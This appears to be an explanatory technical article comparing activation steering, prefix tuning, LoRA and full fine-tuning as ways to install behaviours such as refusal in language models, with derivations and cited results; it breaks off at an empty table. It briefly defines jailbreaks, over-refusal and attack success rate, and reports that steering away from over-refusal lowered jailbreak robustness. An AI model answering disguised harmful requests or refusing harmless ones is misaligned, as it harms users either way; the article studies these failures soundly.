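# What safety behaviours activation steering can install compared with fine-tuning

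## Three ways to change a trained model's behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. After the first long training run, developers usually change the model's behaviour, for example so that it refuses dangerous requests or keeps one character through a long conversation. The most common method is fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour they want. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights.

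Other methods need less computation than full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, also changes the weights, but only by adding a small trained correction. Prefix tuning leaves the weights unchanged and trains extra vectors that the model processes along with the user's text. Activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged, and alters the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it runs. Working out how far these methods can produce the same behaviour takes both mathematics and experiment. Both start with how a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes a single token (a word or a fragment of one).

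### One token through one block

The model first looks up a vector for the token, that is, a list of numbers. In Llama 3 8B, a model whose weights Meta has released, the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers, or blocks, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The vector that the model has computed for a token at a given layer is the token's *activation*. The running vector that every layer reads from and adds to is the *residual stream*. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to act on a model's internals, write one block as two additions:

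x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

They leave out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector before each part. Both parts add to the stream rather than replace it, so the vector that leaves the last block is the sum of all the earlier parts' outputs.

Attention carries information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B, and each head multiplies a token's activation by trained matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of its query q with the key kᵢ of every token up to that point, divides by the square root of the key's length d, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the value vectors vᵢ under those weights:

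output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ / √d)

To "attend" to a token just means giving its value a large weight in this average. Another matrix then maps the heads' outputs back into the stream.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector (to 14,336 entries in Llama 3 8B), a nonlinear function damps some entries, and a second matrix shrinks the result to the vector's original width. After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

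### Where each method acts

Activation steering acts on the residual stream, or on another activation, while the model runs:

h → h + v

A multiplier m often sets the strength, giving h + mv. If v and m are the same for every input, v is a *fixed steering vector*. The next block takes the shifted activation as input, so the queries, keys and values it computes for that token also shift, as does the input to the MLP.

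Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, compared such vectors to "virtual bias terms", a bias being the constant that many network layers add after multiplying by a matrix. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make the comparison exact. If a layer computes Wx + b, adding mv to its output is the same as replacing b with b + mv. A developer could therefore store such a vector in the model file as a bias, which blurs the distinction between changing activations and changing weights. The equivalence no longer holds if the vector is added only at some tokens or varies with the input. In more flexible versions, the addition is a small trained function of h, which Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call an adapter. How much this flexibility helps depends partly on where in the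 block the adapter is placed.

Prefix tuning acts inside attention. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put extra keys P_K and values P_V in front of those that come from the text, at every layer:

K → [P_K; K], V → [P_V; V]

Training sets the values of the extra rows, which don't correspond to any words. Later tokens can attend to these rows as if they were part of the context.

LoRA acts on a weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep the original matrix W frozen and add the product of two thin trained matrices:

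W → W + BA

For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. r caps the *rank* of the correction BA, which is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix's output. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, a developer can compute W + BA once and run the model at its original speed, and can later subtract BA to restore W.

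A trained prefix looks like the odd one out, but He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that it has much the same form as the others. Attention weights sum to one. Let λ be the share that falls on the prefix; the remaining 1 − λ spreads over the real tokens in the same proportions as before. The head's output then becomes

(1 − λ) × (original output) + λ × (weighted average of the prefix values)

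So a prefix also adds a vector to an activation, with a strength λ that depends on the current token's query. He and colleagues rewrote LoRA and the older adapter layers (small trained networks inserted between the parts of a block) as a change Δh to a hidden vector too. The methods differ in how they compute Δh, where they add it and how they scale it. The number of prefix vectors is similar to rank in LoRA, because every change a prefix makes to a head is a combination of the same few value vectors. Xu and colleagues later included steering vectors in a similar scheme as the simplest case, in which Δh is constant.

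The sizes differ much more than the formulas. The table is based on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the size of the one that produces a layer's queries in Llama 3 8B. The prefix figure is based on ten extra key-value pairs, Li and Liang's default length, in a layer whose keys and values are also 4,096 wide in total.

| Method | Change to the computation | Shift in the output at that point | Numbers to set |
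|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of one matrix | W → W + ΔW | ΔW·x | 16,777,216 |
| Prefix of 10 pairs, one layer | extra keys and values | λ × (prefix average − original output) | 81,920 |
| LoRA of rank 8, one matrix | W → W + BA | BA·x | 65,536 |
| Fixed steering vector, one layer | h → h + v | v | 4,096 |

LoRA usually covers many matrices and a prefix covers every layer, while a steering vector may be added at only one layer, so the gap can be even wider for a whole model. LoRA is still small compared with full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by applying LoRA at rank 4 to only the query and value matrices.

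### Where a steering vector comes from

Unlike a prefix or a LoRA correction, a steering vector can be computed without training. Turner and colleagues ran a model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then scaled the difference and added it to the model's activations as it continued a sentence that began "I hate you because". The model wrote a declaration of love.

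One pair of prompts gives a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question written out twice, once ending with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. With a(p, c) for the activation at the answer letter, given question p and answer c, the vector is the difference of means over a set D of such questions:

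v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Subtraction cancels whatever the two versions share, and averaging reduces what is specific to individual questions. Panickssery and colleagues then added v at every token after the user's prompt. They tried all layers and found the largest effect around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Multiplying v by a large number degraded the text, which limited how strongly they could steer the model. Computing a vector took under five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning on a thousand examples took ten minutes on two.

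The other route is gradient training, in which the developer freezes every weight, starts v at zero and trains only v with an ordinary training procedure. Turner and colleagues credit Subramani and others with doing this in 2022, using a separate run of gradient descent for each target sentence. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train one vector at one layer for mathematical reasoning. For many choices of layer, the single vector recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

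They also found that in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector closed more than half of the gap between the untrained model and full training, and its main effect was to raise the probability that an answer would open with the word "To". Appending "To" to every prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. A model that improves this much from one word could already do most of the mathematics, so the vector only had to elicit the ability. It matters how often this is also true of refusal or honesty, because 4,096 numbers may be plenty to elicit a behaviour but far too few to create one.

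### What a method can do, what training finds, what holds

Results on these methods bear on three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is *expressivity*, or whether any setting of the method's parameters produces the behaviour. Theorems address this question, often for one layer or one fixed input. The second is whether training, or taking a difference of means, finds such a setting. The third is whether a setting that works on the data used to find it also works on other data.

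Early work on prefixes showed that training can fail to find a good prefix even when one exists. Li and Liang reported that training the prefix directly was unstable and slightly lowered performance. They got better results by training a smaller matrix and a feed-forward network that together generated the prefix, then keeping only the prefix. Direct training could in principle have reached any prefix generated this way, so the improvement came from a better search rather than extra expressive power. Hu and colleagues also found prefixes hard to train, and performance did not rise steadily as they added trainable parameters. They suspected a further cause, which was that a prefix takes up room the model could otherwise use for text.

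Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The model reached high accuracy on held-out questions of the same format, but the effect did not carry over to open-ended conversation, whereas the effect of steering vectors built from the same kind of data did. For other behaviours, fine-tuning also had a noticeable effect on free text, and in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score it should have raised, from 0.63 to 0.60. These results therefore don't establish that vectors generalise better overall.

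A method may therefore be able to produce a behaviour even if an experiment fails to produce it. Even when a proof shows that the method can produce the behaviour, there may be no known procedure for doing so.

### What it takes to install a behaviour

These comparisons are scattered partly because the methods came from research with different aims. Prefix tuning and LoRA both date from 2021 and were designed to spare developers from keeping a full copy of the model for every task, so their inventors measured accuracy on tasks such as summarising articles. Steering vectors in their present form date from 2023 and came out of interpretability research, where researchers had altered activations mainly to learn what they represent.

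In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) argue that separating steering from fine-tuning and prompting is no longer useful. They define adaptation by its result, as "any systematic method that reliably modifies model behavior to meet new requirements", which covers all three. They liken fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point, and steering to deflecting the path across it. They compare the methods on eight criteria, including reliability, generalisation, specificity (leaving other behaviour alone) and reversibility, and recommend steering for changes that are local, conditional or temporary. Their argument for judging the methods by the same criteria is persuasive. The scores are less certain because, as they acknowledge, they are based on earlier papers and not on new experiments. Reversibility also distinguishes steering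 less from LoRA than from full fine-tuning, because a developer can subtract a LoRA update afterwards.

Safety requires a stricter standard. To *install* a behaviour, a method must pass four tests, whether or not the model could already produce that behaviour. Refusal of harmful requests is a convenient example.

The model must show the behaviour when it is needed, for example by declining to help with a serious crime. The behaviour must also be selective. The model should not refuse harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's homework question, which would be *over-refusal*, and it should not become worse at other tasks, such as arithmetic. The behaviour must generalise to phrasings, topics and languages that the examples did not cover. It must also resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to get an answer to a harmful request by disguising it or wrapping it in a role-play. The standard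 measure of this resistance is the *attack success rate*, the share of such requests that the model answers.

Recent evaluations have moved towards similar standards. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning among the baselines. It holds that good steering must induce the intended behaviour, limit unintended changes and stay robust across inputs and training data. It measures generalisation by dividing the improvement over the unsteered model on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts by the improvement on English ones, so a result of one would mean that the improvement carried over fully. Earlier work gives reason to expect some loss. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors carry over to altered prompts reasonably well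 but imperfectly, and that a vector's success on familiar prompts is a fairly good predictor of its success on new ones.

Resistance to pressure needs separate testing, because success on ordinary requests does not guarantee it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) reports that models steered away from over-refusal stayed largely safe on plainly worded harmful requests, but their robustness to jailbreaks consistently fell. The paper also describes steering models to rely on the documents supplied with a question. Their accuracy held up when there was no document but dropped significantly when the document contained distracting material.

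## What adding to activations can express

The range of behaviours activation steering can install is limited by how the change it makes to an activation h may vary with h. A constant change is the most restricted option. Letting the change depend on h widens the range, and some versions can exactly reproduce the effects of certain weight changes.

### From a constant to a function

With a fixed steering vector, a chemistry question and a joke get an identical push.

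Removing a direction makes the change depend on h. Let d be a vector of length one. The dot product dᵀh measures how far h extends along d, and removal subtracts exactly that component:

h → h − d(dᵀh)

An activation with a large component along d changes a lot, and one with no such component stays as it was. Changing the sign and adding a multiplier a gives amplification, h + a·d(dᵀh). Clamping removes the component and puts a chosen value c in its place:

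h → h − d(dᵀh) + c·d

Adding a fixed vector can do some things that removal and amplification can't. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that amplification scales a component that already exists, so it can't introduce a feature that is absent from the activation. Adding a fixed vector can introduce such a feature, but it can't cancel a component whose size differs from token to token.

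A linear low-rank adapter covers all of these cases. It adds Ah + b, where b is a constant and the matrix A has low rank. ReFT (representation fine-tuning), a widely used family of such adapters, has the form

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

where R has r perpendicular rows of length one, and training sets R, W and b. Suppose that r is 1 and the single row of R is d. Setting W equal to R leaves the fixed vector b·d. Setting W to zero clamps the component along d to the value b, and if b is also zero, the adapter removes the component.

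A nonlinear adapter adds W₂φ(W₁h) to the activation h. W₁ compresses h to r numbers, φ transforms them nonlinearly, and W₂ expands the result to full width. The adapter can change h greatly for some inputs and hardly at all for others. A simple example is a cap, which changes h only when one of its components passes a limit. A smooth φ is approximately linear near zero, so with a small W₁ and a large W₂ this adapter can also approximate any linear adapter that has no constant term.

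The most expressive form of steering adds a vector that can be any function of the input. Adila and colleagues use one such vector, which they call the oracle: the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Adding it reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, but computing it requires already having that model, so it is useful only for analysis.

### Folding steering into the weights

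Xu and colleagues give an equivalence by which a fixed vector can be folded into a bias. This is consistent with Glass and colleagues' statement that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights" if "weights" means only matrices, because a matrix's output varies with its input. Llama models have no bias terms in these layers, so a developer would have to add one to the architecture.

Removal does fit into a matrix. Suppose that a matrix W turns some vector z into the output Wz, which the model adds to the residual stream. Removing the direction d from that output gives

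Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

The developer can therefore replace W with W − ddᵀW once and run the model as usual. The correction's output always lies along d, so it has rank one and a rank-1 LoRA update could store it. The developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because an unedited one could write d back in. These are typically the token embedding table and, in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP's last matrix. The edited model then matches the original model with d removed from its activations at every layer. Removing d at only one layer is different, because earlier layers would still compute with it.

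Glass and colleagues built amplification into five models with 3 to 14 billion weights to shorten their answers. They found d by contrasting prompts that elicit long answers with prompts that ask for a very brief summary, and they tuned a separate strength for each layer. A uniform strength of 1 had produced degenerate text in preliminary tests. With the tuned strengths, average length fell from 108 tokens to 61. Amplification suits this task because every test prompt included an instruction to be brief, so the edit strengthened a response the model was already making.

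A developer can also fold a linear adapter on the MLP's output into the MLP's weights. If the MLP's last matrix W_d maps m to W_d m, the adapter turns this into (I + A)W_d m + b, so the developer replaces W_d with (I + A)W_d and stores b as a bias. An adapter placed after the whole block cannot be folded into the block's weights, because it also changes the signal on the skip connection. That connection carries the block's input to its output unaltered, and no matrix in the block acts on it.

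| Form of steering | Change to h | Where it fits in the existing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | v | a bias |
| Removal or amplification at every layer | −d(dᵀh) or +a·d(dᵀh) | a rank-one change to each matrix that writes to the stream |
| Linear adapter on the MLP's output | Ah + b | the MLP's last matrix and a bias |
| Linear adapter after the whole block | Ah + b | nowhere in that block |
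| Nonlinear adapter | W₂φ(W₁h) | nowhere; it stays a separate module |

### Replacing a weight change with a fixed vector

Replacing a weight update with a steering vector usually loses something. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* studies this in linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into positive weights summing to one. It proves that a rank-one update to the value or output matrix shifts the residual stream along a single direction, whatever the data. For the output matrix, an update baᵀ causes the shift b(aᵀz), whose direction is always b and whose strength varies with the input z. Rank-one updates to the query or key matrix change which tokens the head attends to, so the direction of the shift changes with the context. A fixed vector may therefore be a poor substitute for query and key updates. It is a natural substitute for value and output updates,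 but it still loses the variation in strength.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, give a general recipe for the translation. They multiply a LoRA update by a number s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For small s, the activation on a prompt x is approximately

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s × ∂h/∂s(x, 0)

The derivative is a vector that points in the direction the update pushes this activation. It differs from prompt to prompt, and averaging it over many prompts gives a fixed vector. Using this vector introduces two errors. The activation may follow a curve as s grows, and the error from that is at most proportional to s² and to the second derivative. The average may also fit individual prompts badly, and the bound on that error grows with how fast the derivative changes between prompts.

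The experiments used three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language), alone and in combination, on three models with up to about 7 billion weights. A classifier checked whether each requested style was present. The combined LoRA updates produced it 79.9% of the time, the fixed vectors 46.4%, and vectors from averaged contrast pairs, the method Panickssery and colleagues used, 27.4%. The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the updates covered every layer and the vectors only one. Steering at all layers raised the score on Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 64.7% to 81.2%, compared with 92.4% for LoRA, but lowered it on Mistral-7B from 42.5% to 35.4%.

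The all-layer vectors did worst on analogies, which they produced in 0.3% of cases on Mistral, compared with 76.0% for the weights. This may be because an analogy has to suit the question, while the vectors are the same for every question. But the vectors reached 66.0% on Qwen, so fixed vectors can elicit analogies in some models. Vectors trained directly might also have done better on Mistral than ones derived from LoRA.

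*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models (2026)* points to the same condition for success. It compares the activation difference from each training example with the average of these differences, which is the steering vector. The closer the individual differences were to the vector's direction, the better steering worked on every measure in the study. If the differences point in different directions, their average fits few of the examples well.

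### A gated MLP under two kinds of change

Adila and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning inside the type of MLP that Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use. This type has two expanding matrices. W_u produces a long list of values, and W_g produces a list of gates of the same length. The gates pass through a nonlinear function φ and then multiply the values entry by entry, an operation written ⊙. A third matrix, W_d, shrinks the result to the original width:

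MLP(h) = W_d m, where m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Write g for W_g h and u for W_u h, and suppose that a developer adds a small Δh to the MLP's input. To first order, meaning that terms in the square of the change are left out, the output shifts by

W_d[(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ (W_g Δh) + φ(g) ⊙ (W_u Δh)]

Here φ′ is the slope of φ. The part with W_g is the effect through the gates, and the part with W_u is the effect through the values. If the developer instead makes small changes to the three matrices, the output shifts by

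(ΔW_d)m + W_d[(φ′(g) ⊙ u) ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

The brackets have the same structure, so steering reproduces the fine-tuned bracket if a single Δh satisfies both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the steering formula, because steering the input can affect the MLP's output only by changing m, while fine-tuning can also change the output for a given m.

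For a single token, steering can sometimes make up for the missing term. With h held fixed, the steering formula is a square matrix times Δh. If that matrix has an inverse, every desired shift, including (ΔW_d)m, has a Δh that produces it, although that Δh may be too large for the approximation to hold. But the right Δh differs from token to token. For this reason, Adila and Cooper, two of the same researchers, call the requirement to match the shift very restrictive in their explanatory article *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*. A constant or a low-rank linear function of h will seldom meet it across all tokens.

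Steering the MLP's output avoids the problem, because the addition comes after all the MLP's nonlinear steps. An unrestricted addition could match any change to the three matrices. A ReFT adapter at this point acts like a change to W_d of rank at most r, plus a constant. It can match the effects of ΔW_g and ΔW_u only to the extent that those effects are roughly a linear function of the MLP's output.

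### Why steering after the block recovers more

A block outputs x_mid + MLP(x_mid), so steering that perfectly matches fine-tuning at the MLP still leaves out x_mid. In a Llama model on Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank reasoning questions, Adila and colleagues found that the MLP's output was only 40 to 70% as large as the block's, depending on the layer. They conclude that steering at the MLP can cover at most about 70% of what fine-tuning changes. This evidence is indirect because the ratio compares the sizes of the two outputs, which fine-tuning need not change in proportion.

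Steering after the block has an advantage because the adapter can respond to the whole residual stream, including what attention has just added, whereas an adapter on the MLP's output can respond only to that output. In the extreme case where W_d is zero, the MLP always outputs zero, so an adapter on its output can add only a constant, but an adapter after the block could still respond to the input. The advantage disappears if the added vector is fixed, because adding it to the MLP's output or to the block's output gives the same sum.

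The block's output can also hide information, because it contains only the sum of the two contributions. If x_mid and the MLP's output occupy separate subspaces, a linear adapter after the block can pick out the MLP's part and copy any linear adapter at the MLP without needing a higher rank. In real models the subspaces usually overlap. For that case, Adila and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable relative error is

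Σ wᵢ sin²θᵢ

The weights wᵢ sum to one and reflect how much each component contributes to the shift that the adapter should copy. The angle θᵢ measures how far that component's pattern across the data is from the patterns in the block's output. The adapter can recover a component fully when the angle is zero and not at all when it is a right angle. Linear steering after the block is therefore usually the better choice, but it can't do everything that linear steering at the MLP can.

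### The example with x and ReLU(x)

The skip connection also separates steering from fine-tuning. In Proposition 4.1, Adila and colleagues treat a block as x + W₂F(x), where F is a fixed list of nonlinear features and fine-tuning can change only the output weights W₂. Their example uses ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. In a one-dimensional version, the original block computes x + ReLU(x), which has slope 1 for negative x and slope 2 for positive x.

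| Change | Resulting function | Slope for x < 0 | Slope for x > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x + ReLU(x) | 1 | 2 |
| Tuning the output weight | x + α·ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 + α |
| Linear steering after the block | β(x + ReLU(x)) | β | 2β |
| Both | γ₁x + γ₂ReLU(x) | γ₁ | γ₁ + γ₂ |

Tuning the output weight can turn the function into plain x, but it can't change the slope on the left. Steering can double the whole function, but the slope on the right stays twice the slope on the left. Each method can therefore produce functions that the other can't, and producing the absolute value of x, which has slopes of −1 and 1, requires both. The general proposition extends this pattern to many dimensions. Tuning leaves the x term unchanged, steering can only change x and F(x) together, and combining the methods can produce almost any linear mixture of x and F(x).

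The result assumes that fine-tuning leaves the weights inside F fixed and that steering is linear. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the weights inside F, and two trainable hidden units would be enough to rescale x, because x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). A sufficiently flexible nonlinear adapter could recover x from x + ReLU(x), which always rises with x, and then produce any function of x. The proposition holds for large changes, unlike the expansion of the gated MLP, but both results treat one block in isolation.

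Training the two methods together should help if they complement each other. Adila and colleagues found that the adapter and the LoRA update tended to learn the same directions when trained jointly without constraints, so they forced the two outputs to be perpendicular. The constrained pair scored higher than rank-16 LoRA in five of nine combinations of model and task, by at most 0.6 points, and scored 5.0 points lower on Winogrande with Llama-3.2-1B. The extra expressivity exists in the simplified block, but it made little difference to accuracy on these tasks.

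### Adapters and single vectors in practice

In their main experiments, Adila and colleagues put a linear adapter of rank 8 after every block of four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the adapters separately on six tasks and compared them with full fine-tuning, LoRA of rank 8, and ReFT of rank 8 at every layer. The tasks were yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ), Winogrande, school science (ARC-Challenge), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and evaluating nested expressions about lists of numbers (ListOps). They chose each method's learning rate on separate validation data and averaged five runs for every method except full fine-tuning.

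The adapters trained parameters equal in number to at most 0.04% of the model's weights, compared with 0.26 to 0.45% for LoRA. On average, they scored 0.2 to 0.9 points below full fine-tuning according to the paper, and 0.4 to 1.5 points below according to the ICML 2026 abstract by Adila and colleagues. The adapters beat LoRA on average on the two 1-billion-parameter models, but on Qwen 3 4B they scored 0.9 points below full fine-tuning while LoRA scored 0.8 above it. The paper's claim that the adapters consistently outperform LoRA is therefore too strong.

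ReFT finished 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning on average. That gap supports steering after the block, but the methods compared differed in more than location. The ReFT baseline acted only on selected prompt tokens, while an adapter after the block, as the researchers define it, applies to every activation the block produces. The ReFT adapters also had to keep the rows of R perpendicular. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't fully separate where to steer from how to steer.

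They also trained one fixed vector per layer. On average, these vectors finished roughly 2 to 5 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model, with far fewer trained numbers. ListOps with Qwen 3 4B was the worst case:

| ListOps accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 8 | Adapter after block, rank 8 | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.2 | 60.0 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
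| Gemma-3-1B | 65.8 | 53.6 | 65.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 77.1 | 78.0 | 74.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

On Qwen, the vectors lost 11.8 points, while the rank-8 adapters lost 3.1. Adding the same vector regardless of input seems poorly suited to a task where each step depends on the expression. But this can't fully explain the loss, because a rank-1 adapter, whose effect does vary with the input, scored only 63.6. On the other three models, the vectors came within 4 points of full fine-tuning.

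Single vectors have also done well in mathematics. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on four models. Trained and tested on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.1% to 70.4% with vectors, compared with 74.2% with rank-4 LoRA and 76.5% with full fine-tuning. The instruction-tuned version reached 87.2% with either vectors or full fine-tuning. LoRA usually closed only part of the remaining gap to full fine-tuning, although Sinii and colleagues write that it always closes the gap. The scoring counted only boxed answers, so some of the rise from 1.1% may reflect the model learning the answer format. Sinii and colleagues conclude that the vectors elicit skills the models already had.

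Two models with similar accuracy can still behave differently. Adila and Cooper fitted the best linear map from a model's activations to the oracle's shifts and used it for steering. The steered model's next-word probabilities were about as far from the fine-tuned model's as ReFT's were, or somewhat further. The oracle's shifts lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, but their dependence on the activations was not linear enough for the map to capture. Linear adapters trained directly on a task can still score well, because a task usually has many good solutions and the adapter doesn't have to find the same one as fine-tuning.

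None of these tasks tests safety. They are scored on correct answers, and average accuracy on mathematics or reading is weak evidence of whether a model would refuse the right requests.

### Networks that train only their biases

One theorem seems to show that adding constant vectors to activations can express a very wide range of functions. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) consider a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and frozen. Only the biases of the hidden units are trained. They prove that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any error tolerance, a wide enough network of this kind can approximate the function with probability as close to one as desired. The result covers ReLU units and extends to a network with a skip connection if its input and output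 have the same size.

The proof uses biases to select units from a random hidden layer. Earlier theorems guarantee that some ordinary network approximates the target function. If the random layer is wide enough, it will almost certainly contain a near copy of every unit in that network. A very negative bias keeps a ReLU unit at zero for all the relevant inputs, so the biases can turn off every unit except the copies. The biases are the same for every input, but they determine which units stay active and therefore how the output depends on the input. Similarly, a constant steering vector can have effects that vary with the input, because later layers process the shifted activation through nonlinear functions.

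In image classification tests, training only the biases worked with far smaller networks than the "exceedingly massive" ones in the proof. Williams and colleagues trained a separate set of 32,000 biases for each of seven tasks, using the same random weights for all seven. On most tasks, accuracy was similar to that of a same-sized network with about 25 million trained parameters.

This theorem has little bearing on what one steering vector can do in a language model. It assumes the network can be made as wide as the target function requires, but a developer has to work with a model of fixed width. It also assumes that each hidden unit's bias can be set separately. In Llama 3 8B, a steering vector has only 4,096 entries, and the matrices W_g and W_u convert them into shifts for all 14,336 hidden units in a layer's MLP at once, so a developer can't switch each unit on or off independently.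 The proof also relies on biases large enough to switch off most of the network, which in a trained model would remove useful computation.

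## What a learned prefix can and cannot change

As He and colleagues showed, a prefix draws a head's attention away from the text, reducing the attention on every text token by the same proportion. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) derives a limit on prefix tuning from this fact.

### How a prefix takes attention

Without a prefix, a head gives token j the weight aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵣ), where sⱼ is the token's score. A prefix of one key-value pair has its own score, s_P. It adds exp(s_P) to the denominator and leaves the numerator as it was, so the new weight is

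exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s_P) + Σ exp(sᵣ)) = (1 − λ)aⱼ

where λ is the weight on the prefix. If three tokens had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half of the attention, their weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first token still has twice the weight of the second and six times the weight of the third. Another prefix might take more or less, but no prefix can change these ratios.

Fine-tuning can change a head's query and key matrices, which adds a term to each attention score that depends on both tokens involved. The head can therefore learn to give the third token more attention than the first.

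| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
| With a prefix that takes half | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| After fine-tuning that reverses the order | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | none |

A prefix can sometimes match the output of a head with reversed attention weights without reproducing those weights. Suppose that the three tokens have values of 10, 0 and −10, and that the original head outputs 5 while the reversed head outputs −5. A prefix that has a value of −15 and takes half the attention also gives −5, because half of 5 plus half of −15 is −5. For a second text with the same keys but values of −10, 0 and 10, the reversed head outputs 5, while the prefixed head outputs −10. The outputs differ because the prefix leaves the relative attention weights among the text's tokens unchanged.

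A longer prefix can mix its values differently for each query. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention was split among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the added vector kept roughly the same direction. They suspect that two training goals conflict, because each prefix vector must both attract attention through its key and supply a useful value. That explanation fits their formulation, in which the model computes the key and the value from one trained vector, but it applies less well to prefixes whose keys and values are trained separately.

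Petrov and colleagues conclude that prefix tuning is strictly less expressive than full fine-tuning. But *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that almost any prefix makes a single attention head compute a function that no setting of the head's own weights can reproduce. When a text has only one token, an ordinary head must give that token all of its attention, so its output is a linear function of the token's activation, plus a constant. With the prefix, the share of attention left for the token varies with the token, so the output no longer has this form. A developer therefore can't merge the prefix into the head as they could a LoRA update. The paper also proves that no prefix leaves the head unchanged on every input, so prefix training, unlike LoRA training, can't start from the unaltered model.

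### Sorting numbers with a prefix

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit on transformers small enough to inspect. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits, each between 0 and 7, into ascending order. It got the whole sequence right 91% of the time. When they tried to adapt it to sort in descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85%, while a prefix of one vector stayed at 0%.

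The attention weights explain the difference. To write the first number of its answer, the original model attended mainly to the smallest digits. Full fine-tuning reversed this preference, but the prefix only scaled it down, so the model still attended to the zeros when it needed to attend to the sevens. But full fine-tuning also left the model unable to sort in ascending order at all.

Prefixes worked much better when the model already had the skill. Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer, four-head model on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to every number and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to 90–98%. The model had apparently been computing answers for all four tasks in parallel, and the vector from the prefix selected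 one. Without a prefix, the attention layer's outputs did not indicate which task the model would do, but with prefixes they formed a separate cluster for each task.

With a prefix of ten vectors, a deeper model trained on the same four tasks reached 93% accuracy on a combination it had never seen, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. Such a prefix failed on the "double histogram", which replaces each number with how many times it appears, so that 4, 7, 4 becomes 2, 1, 2. That task requires finding matching tokens and counting them.

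| Tasks in the original training | New task | Accuracy with a prefix |
|---|---|---|
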